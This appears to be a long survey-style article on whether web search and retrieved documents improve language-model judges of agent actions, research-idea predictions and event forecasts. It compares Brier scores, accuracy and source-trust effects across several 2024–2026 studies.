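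A tutorial already contains most of what the screenshots would show the judge, so foresight mainly helps where the tutorial has a gap. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program, within five steps. The tutorial gave three options after selecting Neptune, which were to press G, right-click or double-click, but it omitted that G works only after a click on the main view. Without screenshots, the agent pressed G, which did nothing useful, and ran out of steps. With screenshots, the judge could see that only the right-click worked, and the agent finished in four steps.

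Success rates in some programs changed more than the overall averages. With Qwen3-VL-32B, true screenshots raised success in Celestia from 28% to between 34% and 41%. In Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, they lowered it from 15% to 4% or less. There were only 33 tasks in Celestia and 26 in Lean, so either change could be partly luck.

To find out why true screenshots helped so little, Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sort 2,116 failed OSWorld runs by cause. Most often, the agent didn't understand what counted as success, so it stopped before finishing. For example, the judge accepted a code editor workspace that still contained unwanted folders. The next most common problem was that the judge misread the progress shown in the screenshots. It often repeated an action that had already failed, even when a better one was available.

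The screenshots gave the judge a nearly perfect $P$ for the next few steps in the first section's formula, $V(a) = \sum P \times U$. The judge still failed because it couldn't determine whether those steps brought the user closer to what she had asked for. That judgment concerns $U$, and better documents wouldn't improve it. However, the screenshots covered at most three steps, so the judge still had to predict how the task would end.

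These results come from a single family of models, none of which were trained to read rollouts. Larger models, or judges trained for the purpose, might make better use of the screenshots. The failure categories are only as reliable as Gemini's labels, which no human corrected, but the comparisons of success rates don't depend on them.

### Tutorials written for one task

Only 110 of the 360 OSWorld tutorials were web pages. For each, an annotator had searched Google, picked the most helpful page and completed the task by following it. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 and all the tutorials for the scientific software. For each one, it was given the task and the opening screenshot, searched the web, and wrote instructions for that exact case. Nobody checked these model-written tutorials before the experiment.

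To compare web pages with tutorials written by Gemini, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini write tutorials for the 110 tasks that already had web pages. With Qwen3-VL-32B as both the proposing model and the judge, the success rate within 15 steps was 72.6% with the web pages and 71.4% with Gemini's tutorials. Within 50 steps, it was 74.5% with the web pages and 75.0% with the tutorials. Neither difference is significant.

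One of the researchers also read 20 pairs of tutorials, each with one written by Gemini and one from the web, and preferred Gemini's in 17. Gemini's tutorials named the files and buttons on the user's screen, while the web pages explained the feature in general. Two of Gemini's tutorials omitted a necessary step, as did four of the web pages. This suggests giving a judge of advice a short, model-written briefing on the case at hand instead of general web pages. For example, the briefing could apply the airline's rules to a passenger with one suitcase.

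But Gemini is probably a stronger model than the Qwen models that read its work, so some of the benefit may come from Gemini's own knowledge rather than its search. For one of the 20 tasks, Gemini had also searched for the benchmark's files, a possible source of leakage. The web pages avoid both problems, and giving them to the proposing model and the judge still raised success on the 110 tasks from 61.7% to 72.6% within 15 steps, and from 69.6% to 74.5% within 50.

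### Which research idea will work

The results of research experiments are harder to predict than the results of clicks because no manual describes them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The test had 1,585 pairs taken from conference papers. At least one idea in each pair was published after June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

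A retrieval agent gathers evidence in four steps and can repeat them:

1. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it writes a new query about a similar idea or about one component of the new idea, because nobody has yet published the comparison itself.
2. It retrieves 15 papers from before June 2024.
3. It downloads each paper and summarises what it contains on the query.
4. It removes papers that it considers irrelevant.

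On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 53.0% with summaries of whole papers, compared with 38.8% with only the abstracts and 42.0% without papers. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas, and whole-paper summaries reduced this bias. An abstract usually gives the main claim but leaves out tests of individual components, which may be the most useful evidence about a new combination of components.

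A score of 42.0% looks worse than guessing, but the scoring is stricter than usual. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winning idea both times. If $c$ is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree, and $q$ is the share of those on which the model is right, then

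$$\text{accuracy} = c \times q$$

Random guessing would give consistent answers on half the pairs and be right on half of those, for a score of 25%. A model that always chose the first idea would score 0. A model with no knowledge could reach 50% only by answering consistently on every pair.

So GPT-4.1's 42.0% without papers could mean that it was consistent on 84% of pairs and right on half of those, or consistent on 60% and right on 70% of those. The papers may therefore have raised its score by making it more consistent, without making it much better informed. Its 53.0% with whole-paper summaries is three points above the highest score expected from a model with no knowledge, and on 600 pairs that gap could easily be luck.

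On the full test, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with retrieval, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. These models are old now, and a current one might do better with the same papers.

Training made a much bigger difference. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, with the retrieved papers and correct answers, and its accuracy rose to 77.0%. They didn't test the fine-tuned model without the papers, so retrieval's contribution to that figure is unknown. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5-turbo raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

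The fine-tuned model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. This suggests it wasn't just choosing whichever idea looked newer, a shortcut that could work well because papers usually report that their own new method wins. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut would have picked the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it would have picked the loser. The model seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it can't be relying on any one of them alone.

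The fine-tuned model also did better than human experts on 45 pairs about language models. It was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), while the majority view of five researchers on each pair was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of its lead is very uncertain. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the model scored 63.6%. Using unpublished ideas is the best protection against leakage, but a sample this small is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

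A later study casts some doubt on how much retrieved papers help once a model has been trained for the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a similar task. The model was given the goal and the two ideas but no retrieved papers, and it scored 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this fine-tuning.

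The match with Wen and colleagues' 77.0% is a coincidence, because the two figures come from different test sets. Mule and colleagues took their pairs from public leaderboards and asked about one benchmark at a time. Their main test set also covers the same years as their training set, so the model may already have learned some of the results. Still, a small model can apparently learn a good deal about which ideas work without looking anything up at prediction time.

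### Records of earlier experiments

Results from similar experiments may be better evidence than papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this with 2,653 records of their own experiments on training and running language models. Each record gives the set-up, the change the researchers made and how much it helped or hurt. Their system puts a fixed set of past records in the prompt and asks Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of a new change. It doesn't search for papers or choose which records to read.

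Spearman correlation measured how well the predicted ranking of changes matched the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Giving the model records from the same set-up raised the average correlation across five set-ups from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to pick three of 16 proposed changes to try, the records reduced the loss from missing the best one by 58% on average.

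In one of the five set-ups, Wang and colleagues found that giving a model the records improved its predictions more than longer reasoning or switching to a better model did. Asking Claude Opus 5 to reason as long as possible raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it the records, with reasoning at the lowest setting, raised it to 0.89. They also tried 13 models, and the worst one with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best one without them (0.62).

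Records from other set-ups helped less. Across five set-ups for the first stage of training a language model, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Predictions of each effect's size improved by only 7% on average, and in one set-up they got worse. In another, the records didn't help the model choose which changes to try.

Records from one set-up can be misleading in another. Variants of Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, had mostly improved results in set-ups other than one called Nanochat. A simple statistical method that averages the most similar records therefore predicted that a new variant would improve Nanochat's score by 0.018. The variant made the score worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon and had little to gain. Claude, working without records, predicted that the score would get worse by 0.035. A judge of advice could make the same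 mistake as the statistical method if it read that withholding rent usually gets boilers repaired in a city that legally protects tenants who do so, and applied this to a city without that protection.

A housing guide is more like a tutorial than a set of records. It explains how to give notice and what the law requires of the landlord, but it doesn't show how often landlords repair the boiler or start eviction proceedings instead. To estimate that, a language-model judge would need records like Wang and colleagues', including cases that went badly. Published tribunal decisions are close to such records, but they cover only disputes that reached a tribunal. They leave out landlords who fixed the boiler after the first missed payment, so a judge that relied on these decisions would probably overestimate the risk of eviction.

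## Results on forecasting public events

Every forecast of a public event can eventually be checked against the outcome, and there are many such events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions sampled from more than 600,000 settled markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The main tests of *R-WoM*, by comparison, used about 200 computer tasks. Event forecasting therefore offers the best measurements of how much searching improves probability estimates. But these forecasts don't predict what would happen if someone followed a piece of advice.

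### Why a good forecast can mislead about an action

Suppose someone asks a forecaster whether the tenant's landlord will repair her boiler by the end of the month. The forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that she will report him to the city's housing inspectors, a 90% chance of a repair if she does, and a 30% chance if she doesn't. The forecast probability of a repair is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

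Forecasts like this could be perfectly calibrated over many such cases and still mislead the tenant. The 75% is high because the forecaster expects her to report her landlord. If she took it as a sign that she needn't report him, her real chance of a repair would be 30%. Reporting him adds 60 points, which she needs to know but can't learn from the forecast.

Better searching wouldn't fix this. If the forecaster found a post in which she said she had already filled in the complaint form, it would raise its forecast to nearly 90%. That forecast would be better, but it would be even further from her chances if she did nothing.

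Researchers often choose event forecasting because it doesn't require them to simulate how the world would have responded to an action. The agents in *FutureSim* can't influence the events they predict, so the researchers can replay what happened. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) limit their system to predicting whether an event will happen by a given date, and say that "if" questions would need significant further work. Results from such studies can show how well a model turns news into a probability, but not whether it can separate the effect of an action from what would have happened anyway.

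### An early gain from searching

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that clearly benefited from searching. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches two news services, and has GPT-3.5 discard irrelevant articles based only on the title and first 250 words. GPT-4 then forecasts from summaries of up to 15 articles. The test used 914 questions from five forecasting sites, with forecasts at up to five dates for each question.

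Without retrieval or fine-tuning, the system's Brier score was 0.206. Retrieval improved it to 0.186, and fine-tuning GPT-4 on earlier forecasts that had beaten the crowd improved it further to 0.179. The combined forecast of the sites' human users was still much better, at 0.149.

Finding more articles didn't clearly bring the system closer to the crowd's accuracy. When it found at least five relevant articles, its score improved from 0.179 to 0.175, but the crowd's score on the same forecasts also improved, from 0.149 to 0.142. Widely reported events may be easier to predict.

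### Search methods and market prices

Other early studies found no such benefit. Alur and colleagues cite two, including one in which the best forecaster didn't search and adding search made it worse. They suspected the search methods were too crude, and that some forecasters had less to gain from searching because they could already see market prices, which summarise a lot of news.

A forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater uses OpenAI's o3. Ten agents research each question separately, and a supervisor compares their reasoning and searches again where they disagree. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, so a formula then moves the final probability further from 0.5.

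To measure the effect of search, Alur and colleagues removed the supervisor and the formula and ran the agents on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Without search, the Brier score was 0.1230. They then tested two unnamed search providers, each with one version in which the model wrote three queries and read the results, and another in which it could keep searching in response to what it found.

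| ForecastBench, 498 questions (Brier score) | Three queries, written in advance | Agent decides what to search next |
|---|---|---|
| Provider B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Provider A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

The improvement in score ranged from 0.001 for the weakest combination to 0.009 for the strongest. An earlier study could easily have missed a gain as small as 0.001. Switching search provider made slightly more difference than letting the agent choose its next query. Alur and colleagues think provider A did better because it returns direct answers to questions, while provider B returns web pages with little relevant text. The best version could also search the firm's own news collection, which may account for some of its lead.

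Alur and colleagues conclude that access to market prices strongly reduces the effect of search, but their evidence for this is less convincing. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, searching improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 with prices hidden and from 0.103 to 0.075 with prices shown. Showing prices reduced the gain only from 0.031 to 0.028.

Prices replaced some of the research. Showing the price to a model that couldn't search improved its score by 0.013, or 42% of the improvement from searching with prices hidden. But a model that already had the price still gained almost as much from searching. Copying the price would have scored 0.096, better than the 0.103 the model scored with the price and no search.

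By far the largest gain came from a live test in August 2025, with prices hidden. On the 64 markets that settled within 11 days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. Leakage can't explain a gain on live markets. (On ForecastBench, where it could have, the researchers' leakage checks changed the score by less than 0.001.)

A score of 0.361 is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The formula may have contributed, because it also makes wrong forecasts more extreme. If the system gives a probability of 0.60 to an event that doesn't happen, the formula raises this to 0.67, and the penalty grows from 0.36 to 0.45. So the live test may exaggerate how badly a more cautious unaided forecaster would do.

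Another 1,750 forecasts concerned markets that were still open, so Alur and colleagues compared them with the current price. The mean squared difference from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. Searching brought the system's forecasts closer to the traders' view, though the traders could have been wrong.

### Early and late in a market's life

Halawi and colleagues averaged their forecasts over several dates, and the settled markets in the live test were all within days of their outcome. In TimeSeek, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of timing directly, using 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. There were 30 markets each on politics, sports, economic data, science and technology, and financial markets. Half ran for more than 89 days.

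Ten models forecast each market at five points in its life, once with web search and once without. The prompt was the same each time and never included the price. This produced 15,000 forecasts, which Lee and colleagues scored against the market price at that moment:

$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the market}}$$

The skill score is 0 when the model does as well as the market and positive when it does better. If the market's Brier score is 0.10 and the model's is 0.12, the skill score is −0.2.

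| Share of the market's life elapsed | Average change from searching, ten models | Models that searching made worse | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.06 | 3 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| 25% | +0.20 | 1 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| 50% | +0.23 | 1 | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| 75% | +0.34 | 1 | −0.98 | −0.17 |
| 99% | +1.18 | 0 | −2.21 | −0.83 |

Searching helped most near the end of the forecasting period, when the news was closest to revealing the outcome. Four of the ten models beat the market at the start, but all ten did much worse than it near the end, even with search, because traders read the same news.

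The skill score exaggerates the late gains because the market's own Brier score shrinks as the outcome becomes clear. An improvement of 0.05 in a model's Brier score adds 0.25 to its skill score when the market scores 0.20, but adds 1.0 when the market scores 0.05. Still, the average gain in skill score was 20 times as large at the end as at the start, so the gain in Brier points would also be larger at the end unless the market's Brier score had fallen to less than a twentieth of its opening value.

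Models did worse with search in six cases. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-k2 did worse at the start of the markets' life, Kimi-k2 also did worse at the 50% and 75% points, and Intellect-3 did worse at the 25% point. Over all five points combined, searching raised every model's skill score. The gain was 0.59 for Grok 4.1-fast and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 0.14 each for GPT-5.2 and Kimi-k2.

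These differences were large enough to change which model was best. Without search, GPT-5.2 had a skill score of −0.39 and Claude Opus 4.5 had −0.59. With search, GPT-5.2 rose to −0.25 and Claude to −0.07. A developer who compared the two models without search would have chosen the worse one for a judge that searches.

The effect of searching also depended on the subject. Searching helped all ten models on economic data, by 0.96 on average, and all ten on sports, by 0.39. It helped five models on financial markets, four on science and technology, and only three on politics. GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 on politics without search, nearly matching the market, but fell to −0.48 with search.

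Lee and colleagues suggest that the public web lacks the relevant information in some subjects. That would explain why searching didn't help there, but not why it made forecasts worse. They also suggest that search can bring in noisy or conflicting material, which fits the political results better. Forecasting an inflation figure probably requires last month's number and a few published estimates, whereas a search about a vote in Congress will turn up a lot of confident opinion.

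More searching didn't always go with better forecasts. Claude did worst with 1 to 3 searches (−0.81), beat the market with 4 to 7 (+0.11), and lost to it with 13 or more (−0.12). Claude chose how often to search and may have searched more on harder questions, so these results don't show that a limit of seven searches would help.

The models were most useful when the traders were unsure. Seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was within 10 points of 50%, but none did when it was above 90% or below 10%. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it beat the market in 81% of the evenly balanced cases and 20% of the near-certain ones.

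These figures are estimates without confidence intervals, and the results for each subject come from only 30 markets. GPT-5.2's sharp drop in performance on politics could be due to a few events that it predicted badly on several dates. The search tool relied on date filters to exclude later information, but some may have leaked through and inflated some of the gains.

### One query or many

*FutureSim* tests a harder kind of forecast, in which the model has to name the answer itself, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister. The 330 questions come from Al Jazeera reports published in early 2026. The model can name up to five possible answers to each question and gives each one a probability. Its Brier skill score differs from the one in TimeSeek:

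$$\text{Brier skill score} = 1 - \sum_{o} (p_o - y_o)^2$$

Here $p_o$ is the probability the model gives to answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the model didn't name it. A model scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the correct answer, −1 if it puts it all on a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives no answer. A model that gives 0.2 to the correct name and 0.7 to a wrong one scores 1 − 0.64 − 0.49 = −0.13, which is worse than giving no answer.

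GPT-5.5 answered each question separately, one day before the question resolved. With no limit on searches, the answer it rated most likely was correct 31.2% of the time. When it received only the results of a single search for the question's title, accuracy was about half that, and the skill score was strongly negative because the model assigned high probabilities to wrong answers based on little evidence.

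GPT-5.5 also forecast through the whole three months, updating its forecasts as news arrived. Its final accuracy was 24.8%. When the news stopped after the first day, final accuracy fell to 17.9%, though GPT-5.5 could still search over seven million older articles. Without new articles, it kept returning to the same evidence and growing more confident, and its skill score ended below 0.

None of these tests removed search altogether, so they measure the benefit of more searching or newer articles, not the full difference between forecasting with and without search. Higher accuracy didn't always come with better probabilities. The separate forecasts on the last day were more accurate than the daily updates (31.2% against 24.8%), but their skill score was not significantly higher. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 had a very poor skill score even though it could still search.

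However, a single round of retrieval can help, at least for a weaker model. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked small Qwen3 models similar open-ended questions and gave them passages from a fixed news archive. To guard against leakage, they supplied only articles published at least a month before the outcome. They still report that the models did much better with retrieval than without it, but they measured this on a small set of questions that they used to develop their system.

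This makes it unlikely that *FutureSim*'s single query failed merely because one round of retrieval is useless. Chandak and colleagues compared one round of retrieval with no evidence, while *FutureSim* compared it with a strong agent that could follow up on what it found.

### Why the gains differ so much

Halawi et al. and Alur et al. both report ordinary Brier scores with and without search, so their gains are on the same scale. The skill scores from TimeSeek and *FutureSim* use different reference points, so they cannot be ranked against these figures or each other.

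| Event forecasts | Model | Brier score, no search | Brier score, search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five forecasting sites, 914 questions | GPT-4 | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.020 |
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | o3 | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.009 |
| The 76 market questions in ForecastBench, prices hidden | o3 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| The same 76 questions, prices shown | o3 | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Live markets, 64 questions, prices hidden | o3 | 0.361 | 0.100 | 0.261 |

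The same model gained 0.009 in one test and 0.261 in another, so the model alone can't explain the range. One likely reason is that the tests used events from different times after the model's training data ended. Alur and colleagues give two dates for the end of o3's training data, October 2023 and May 2024. The ForecastBench questions date from July 2024, at most nine months later. The live markets were open in August 2025, more than 14 months after the later date, so an unaided model would have missed over a year of news about the people and disputes in question.

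The live markets in the table also settled within days, so a recent article could nearly give the answer. TimeSeek likewise found the largest gains from searching on the last day. Some questions need little news at any time. ForecastBench includes questions on chess ratings, where a player's past results are a good guide. That may be why searching improved the score less on the full set than on the market questions, although the two experiments may also have used different versions of the system.

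The search method also affects the gain, but much less. On ForecastBench, the best method gained 0.008 more than the worst. Showing the market price reduced the gain by only 0.003. This is mildly encouraging for an outcome judge, which would have to search without a market price on questions such as whether a landlord will fix a boiler.

Newer models still need current news to forecast events that happen after their training, although their more recent training data should help on old questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only what it had learned in training and had a Brier score of 0.273 on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Its AUC of 0.68 shows that it could tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that answering 0.5 every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25.

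The effect of timing is the hardest to apply to advice. Researchers often let the model search until just before the outcome. *FutureSim*'s single-query test did so, and *Hindcast* (2026) also compares forecasters with and without search on the day before each market closes. An outcome judge has to search when someone asks for advice, which for the tenant may be months before a tribunal hears her case. The gains TimeSeek found at the start of a market are therefore a better guide to how much searching would help the judge than those from the last day. At the start, searching made three of the ten models worse.

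## Irrelevant, unreliable and planted sources

Lee and colleagues suspected that searching made some event forecasts worse because it returned noisy or conflicting pages. Ordinary news about the right subject can also make forecasts worse. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, on 500 settled questions from prediction platforms, with and without articles from a news archive. The archive supplied only pages crawled before the forecast date, so leakage is unlikely to explain the results.

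### Better ranking, worse probabilities

Only 15% of the events happened, and both models' forecasts were too high on average even before they read any news.

| Event forecasts, 500 questions | Average forecast | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no search | 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, search | 0.49 | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, search, cautious prompt and stricter filter | 0.39 | 0.744 | 0.184 |
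| Hermes, no search | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, search | 0.48 | 0.750 | 0.226 |
| A forecast of 0.15 every time | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.127 |

Searching improved the ranking of both models' forecasts but worsened their Brier scores, which is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Suppose a judge forecasts eviction for five tenants, one of whom later loses her home. Without searching, it gives her a probability of 0.3 and the others 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. After searching, it gives her 0.6 and each of the others 0.5. She ranks above all four instead of three, so the AUC rises from 0.75 to 1. But the Brier score worsens from 0.154 to 0.232, because the judge gives a 50% chance of eviction to four people who keep their homes.

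The Brier score splits into two parts that make this easier to see:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2=(\bar p-\bar y)^2+\text{Var}(p-y)$$

The first part is the penalty for an average forecast $\bar p$ that differs from the share of events that happened, $\bar y$. The second measures how much the individual errors vary around their average. For Qwen, the first part rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116, which accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in error. For Hermes, the first part accounts for all of the increase.

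News tends to cover things that might happen more than things that won't. Qwen's average forecast was 0.20 with no articles and 0.46 with three to five. This may be because events that attract coverage are more likely to happen, but the average forecast also rose by 0.03 to 0.07 when every question came with five extra articles that gave equal weight to both outcomes. A judge that searches for stories about withholding rent will probably find tenants who got into trouble, because the news rarely covers landlords who just make the repairs.

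The cautious version of Qwen recovered 0.066 of the 0.091 lost. According to its prompt, most questions of this kind resolve as "no", and coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The recovery can't all be attributed to the prompt, because this version also used the stricter relevance filter. The prompt also hinted at the test's answers, 85% of which were "no". The cautious version still did worse than the original version without search, and worse than forecasting 0.15 every time. There is no result for the cautious prompt without search, which might have done better still.

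Another remedy was to have Qwen make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and take the median. This improved the original searching version's score from 0.250 to 0.222.

These are small models, and the larger ones in TimeSeek mostly gained from searching, so the bias may differ in size for larger models. It matters most for a judge that compares a risk with a fixed limit. The man's separate tickets break even at a 20% risk of missing the second flight. If searching added 0.16 to every risk, as it did on average for Qwen, the judge would estimate a 10% risk as 26% and reject a good plan. A judge that only ranks itineraries would be safer if searching inflated all their risks equally, but it may not, because some options attract more coverage than others.

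### The wrong subject, rumours and recent headlines

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked at what goes wrong in individual forecasts. They asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) 150 questions about events from January to July 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The averages below come from their results.

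| Event forecasts, 25 questions per subject | Accuracy, four models, no news | Accuracy, four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

Across all six subjects, news lowered average accuracy slightly, from 64% to 62%. GPT-5 was the only model that improved overall, and its accuracy didn't fall in any subject. But with only 25 questions per subject, one answer changes a model's score in that subject by 4 points.

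Accuracy is a safer guide here than the paper's Brier scores. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If the model always gave the answer it rated more likely, right answers would score at most 0.25 each and wrong ones at most 1, so the average could be no higher than 0.34. The model's confidence in a "no" may have been mistakenly used as its probability of "yes".

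Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news misled the models, and give an example of each:

| Question | Failure | Probability of "yes", no news | With news | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will MATS applications open in March? | Definition drift | 0.58 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June? | Rumour anchoring | 0.12 | 0.42 | No |
| S&P 500 above 6,050 on 13 June? | Recency bias | 0.34 | 0.54 | No |

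In the first case, the model mistakenly relied on snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials as the academic programme in the question. It reasoned that registration for a show in March would open months earlier.

A judge of advice could easily do the same. If the tenant lives in Portland, Maine, a search for "Portland withholding rent" may return Oregon law. The airport's 60-minute minimum for single tickets could mislead the judge in a similar way, because the page is about the right airport but a different kind of passenger. One remedy is to write down the identifying details (the state, the date, the type of ticket) before searching and check every page against them, though Karkar and Chopra didn't test this.

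In the tariff example, Karkar and Chopra write that speculative headlines flipped the model's answer to "yes" with a confidence of 0.65, but the full trace in their appendix shows it still answering "no", with the probability of "yes" rising to 0.42. Part of that rise seems reasonable, because the snippets put the existing tariff as high as 145%, which should make 150% seem more likely. A judge could still guard against rumours by noting whether each page reports something that has happened or something that somebody expects.

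The share-index example is weaker evidence of recency bias. Without news, the model had no current figure for the index. It estimated a 25 to 40% chance if the index stood between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50 to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. Given news that the index was near 6,000, it gave a probability of 0.54, roughly in line with its earlier estimates. The answer turned out to be no, but one outcome can't show that 0.54 was too high. To demonstrate recency bias, researchers would need many such forecasts that were too high, on average, after a run of good news.

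### Deciding whether the pages are good enough

The usual remedy for irrelevant pages is to filter them out, but relevant pages don't always help. Wen and colleagues found that on-topic abstracts lowered accuracy in predicting research results. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reports a similar effect in checking scientific claims. On one of its five sets of claims, both models did worse with the five top-ranked abstracts than with no search, and one model also did worse on two other sets. Agents that could adapt their searches did better than this single-search method on almost every set.

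A judge could also check whether the pages it has found are enough to answer the question, and abstain or search again if they aren't. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable this check is. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, read the passages retrieved for HotpotQA questions and decide whether they were enough. They counted the passages as sufficient only if they included both of the passages needed for the answer.

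The model recognised 77% of the sufficient sets, but it also approved 17 to 19% of the insufficient ones. Because sufficient sets were rare, these errors would make up a large share of its approvals. With one retrieval method, only 150 in every 1,000 sets were sufficient. The model would approve about 116 of those and about 145 of the 850 insufficient ones, so more than half of its approvals would be wrong. With the other two methods, slightly under half would be wrong.

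Some of these approvals may be justified, because a model can sometimes answer from only one of the two passages or from another page that contains the same fact. Still, a judge that searches until it approves its own evidence would often stop too early.

A developer who has measured both error rates on labelled cases can at least correct the total:

$$\text{share sufficient}=\frac{\text{share approved}-\text{false approval rate}}{\text{true approval rate}-\text{false approval rate}}$$

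With 31% of sets approved, a false approval rate of 19% and a true approval rate of 77%, the corrected approval rate is (0.31 − 0.19)/(0.77 − 0.19), or about 21%, which matches the labels. The correction doesn't identify which approvals are wrong, so it helps to evaluate a judge but not to improve individual verdicts.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. On HotpotQA, with a retrieval method that combined word matching and embeddings, Apertus 8B abstained on 4% of questions whose passages were insufficient, and Qwen3.5 9B abstained on 46%. Accuracy scores don't always show this difference. On another question set, these two models and a third each answered about 24% of questions correctly, but the share of cases in which they either answered correctly from sufficient passages or abstained when the passages were insufficient ranged from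 16% for Apertus to 50% for Qwen3.5.

### Which sources a model believes

A page about the right case can still be untrustworthy. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models take the source into account by giving 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, with each fact attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, and ranked private individuals and social media accounts last.

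That ordering would serve a judge of tenancy advice fairly well, but only if somebody labels the source correctly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a claimed source changes the weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing authenticates the claim. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, by contrast, the same article moved the forecasters' predictions equally whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure site. One possible reason is that the system dropped the publisher's name when it condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting.

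Models also respond to signs of rigour in the text. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the real width would be about 3.5 points.

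All six models nearly always caught this error when they reviewed the claim by itself. But in the discussion, where the source disagreed with the other three, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check the statistics, and concluded that this only made them more sceptical of all statistics, valid or not. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reliance on impossible and valid statistics fell about equally. But Claude Opus 4.5 showed at least some ability to tell them apart. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenting one, its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.05.

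A judge might do better by checking each page's figures separately before comparing pages. It would need to name the specific fault, because all six models criticised every claim they reviewed alone, including the valid ones. Asking for a general trust rating seems to add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's score on factual questions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when it assessed the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers.

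### Several pages with one origin

Five websites may carry the same agency report about an airport strike. They look like five independent sources, although only one reporter spoke to the union.

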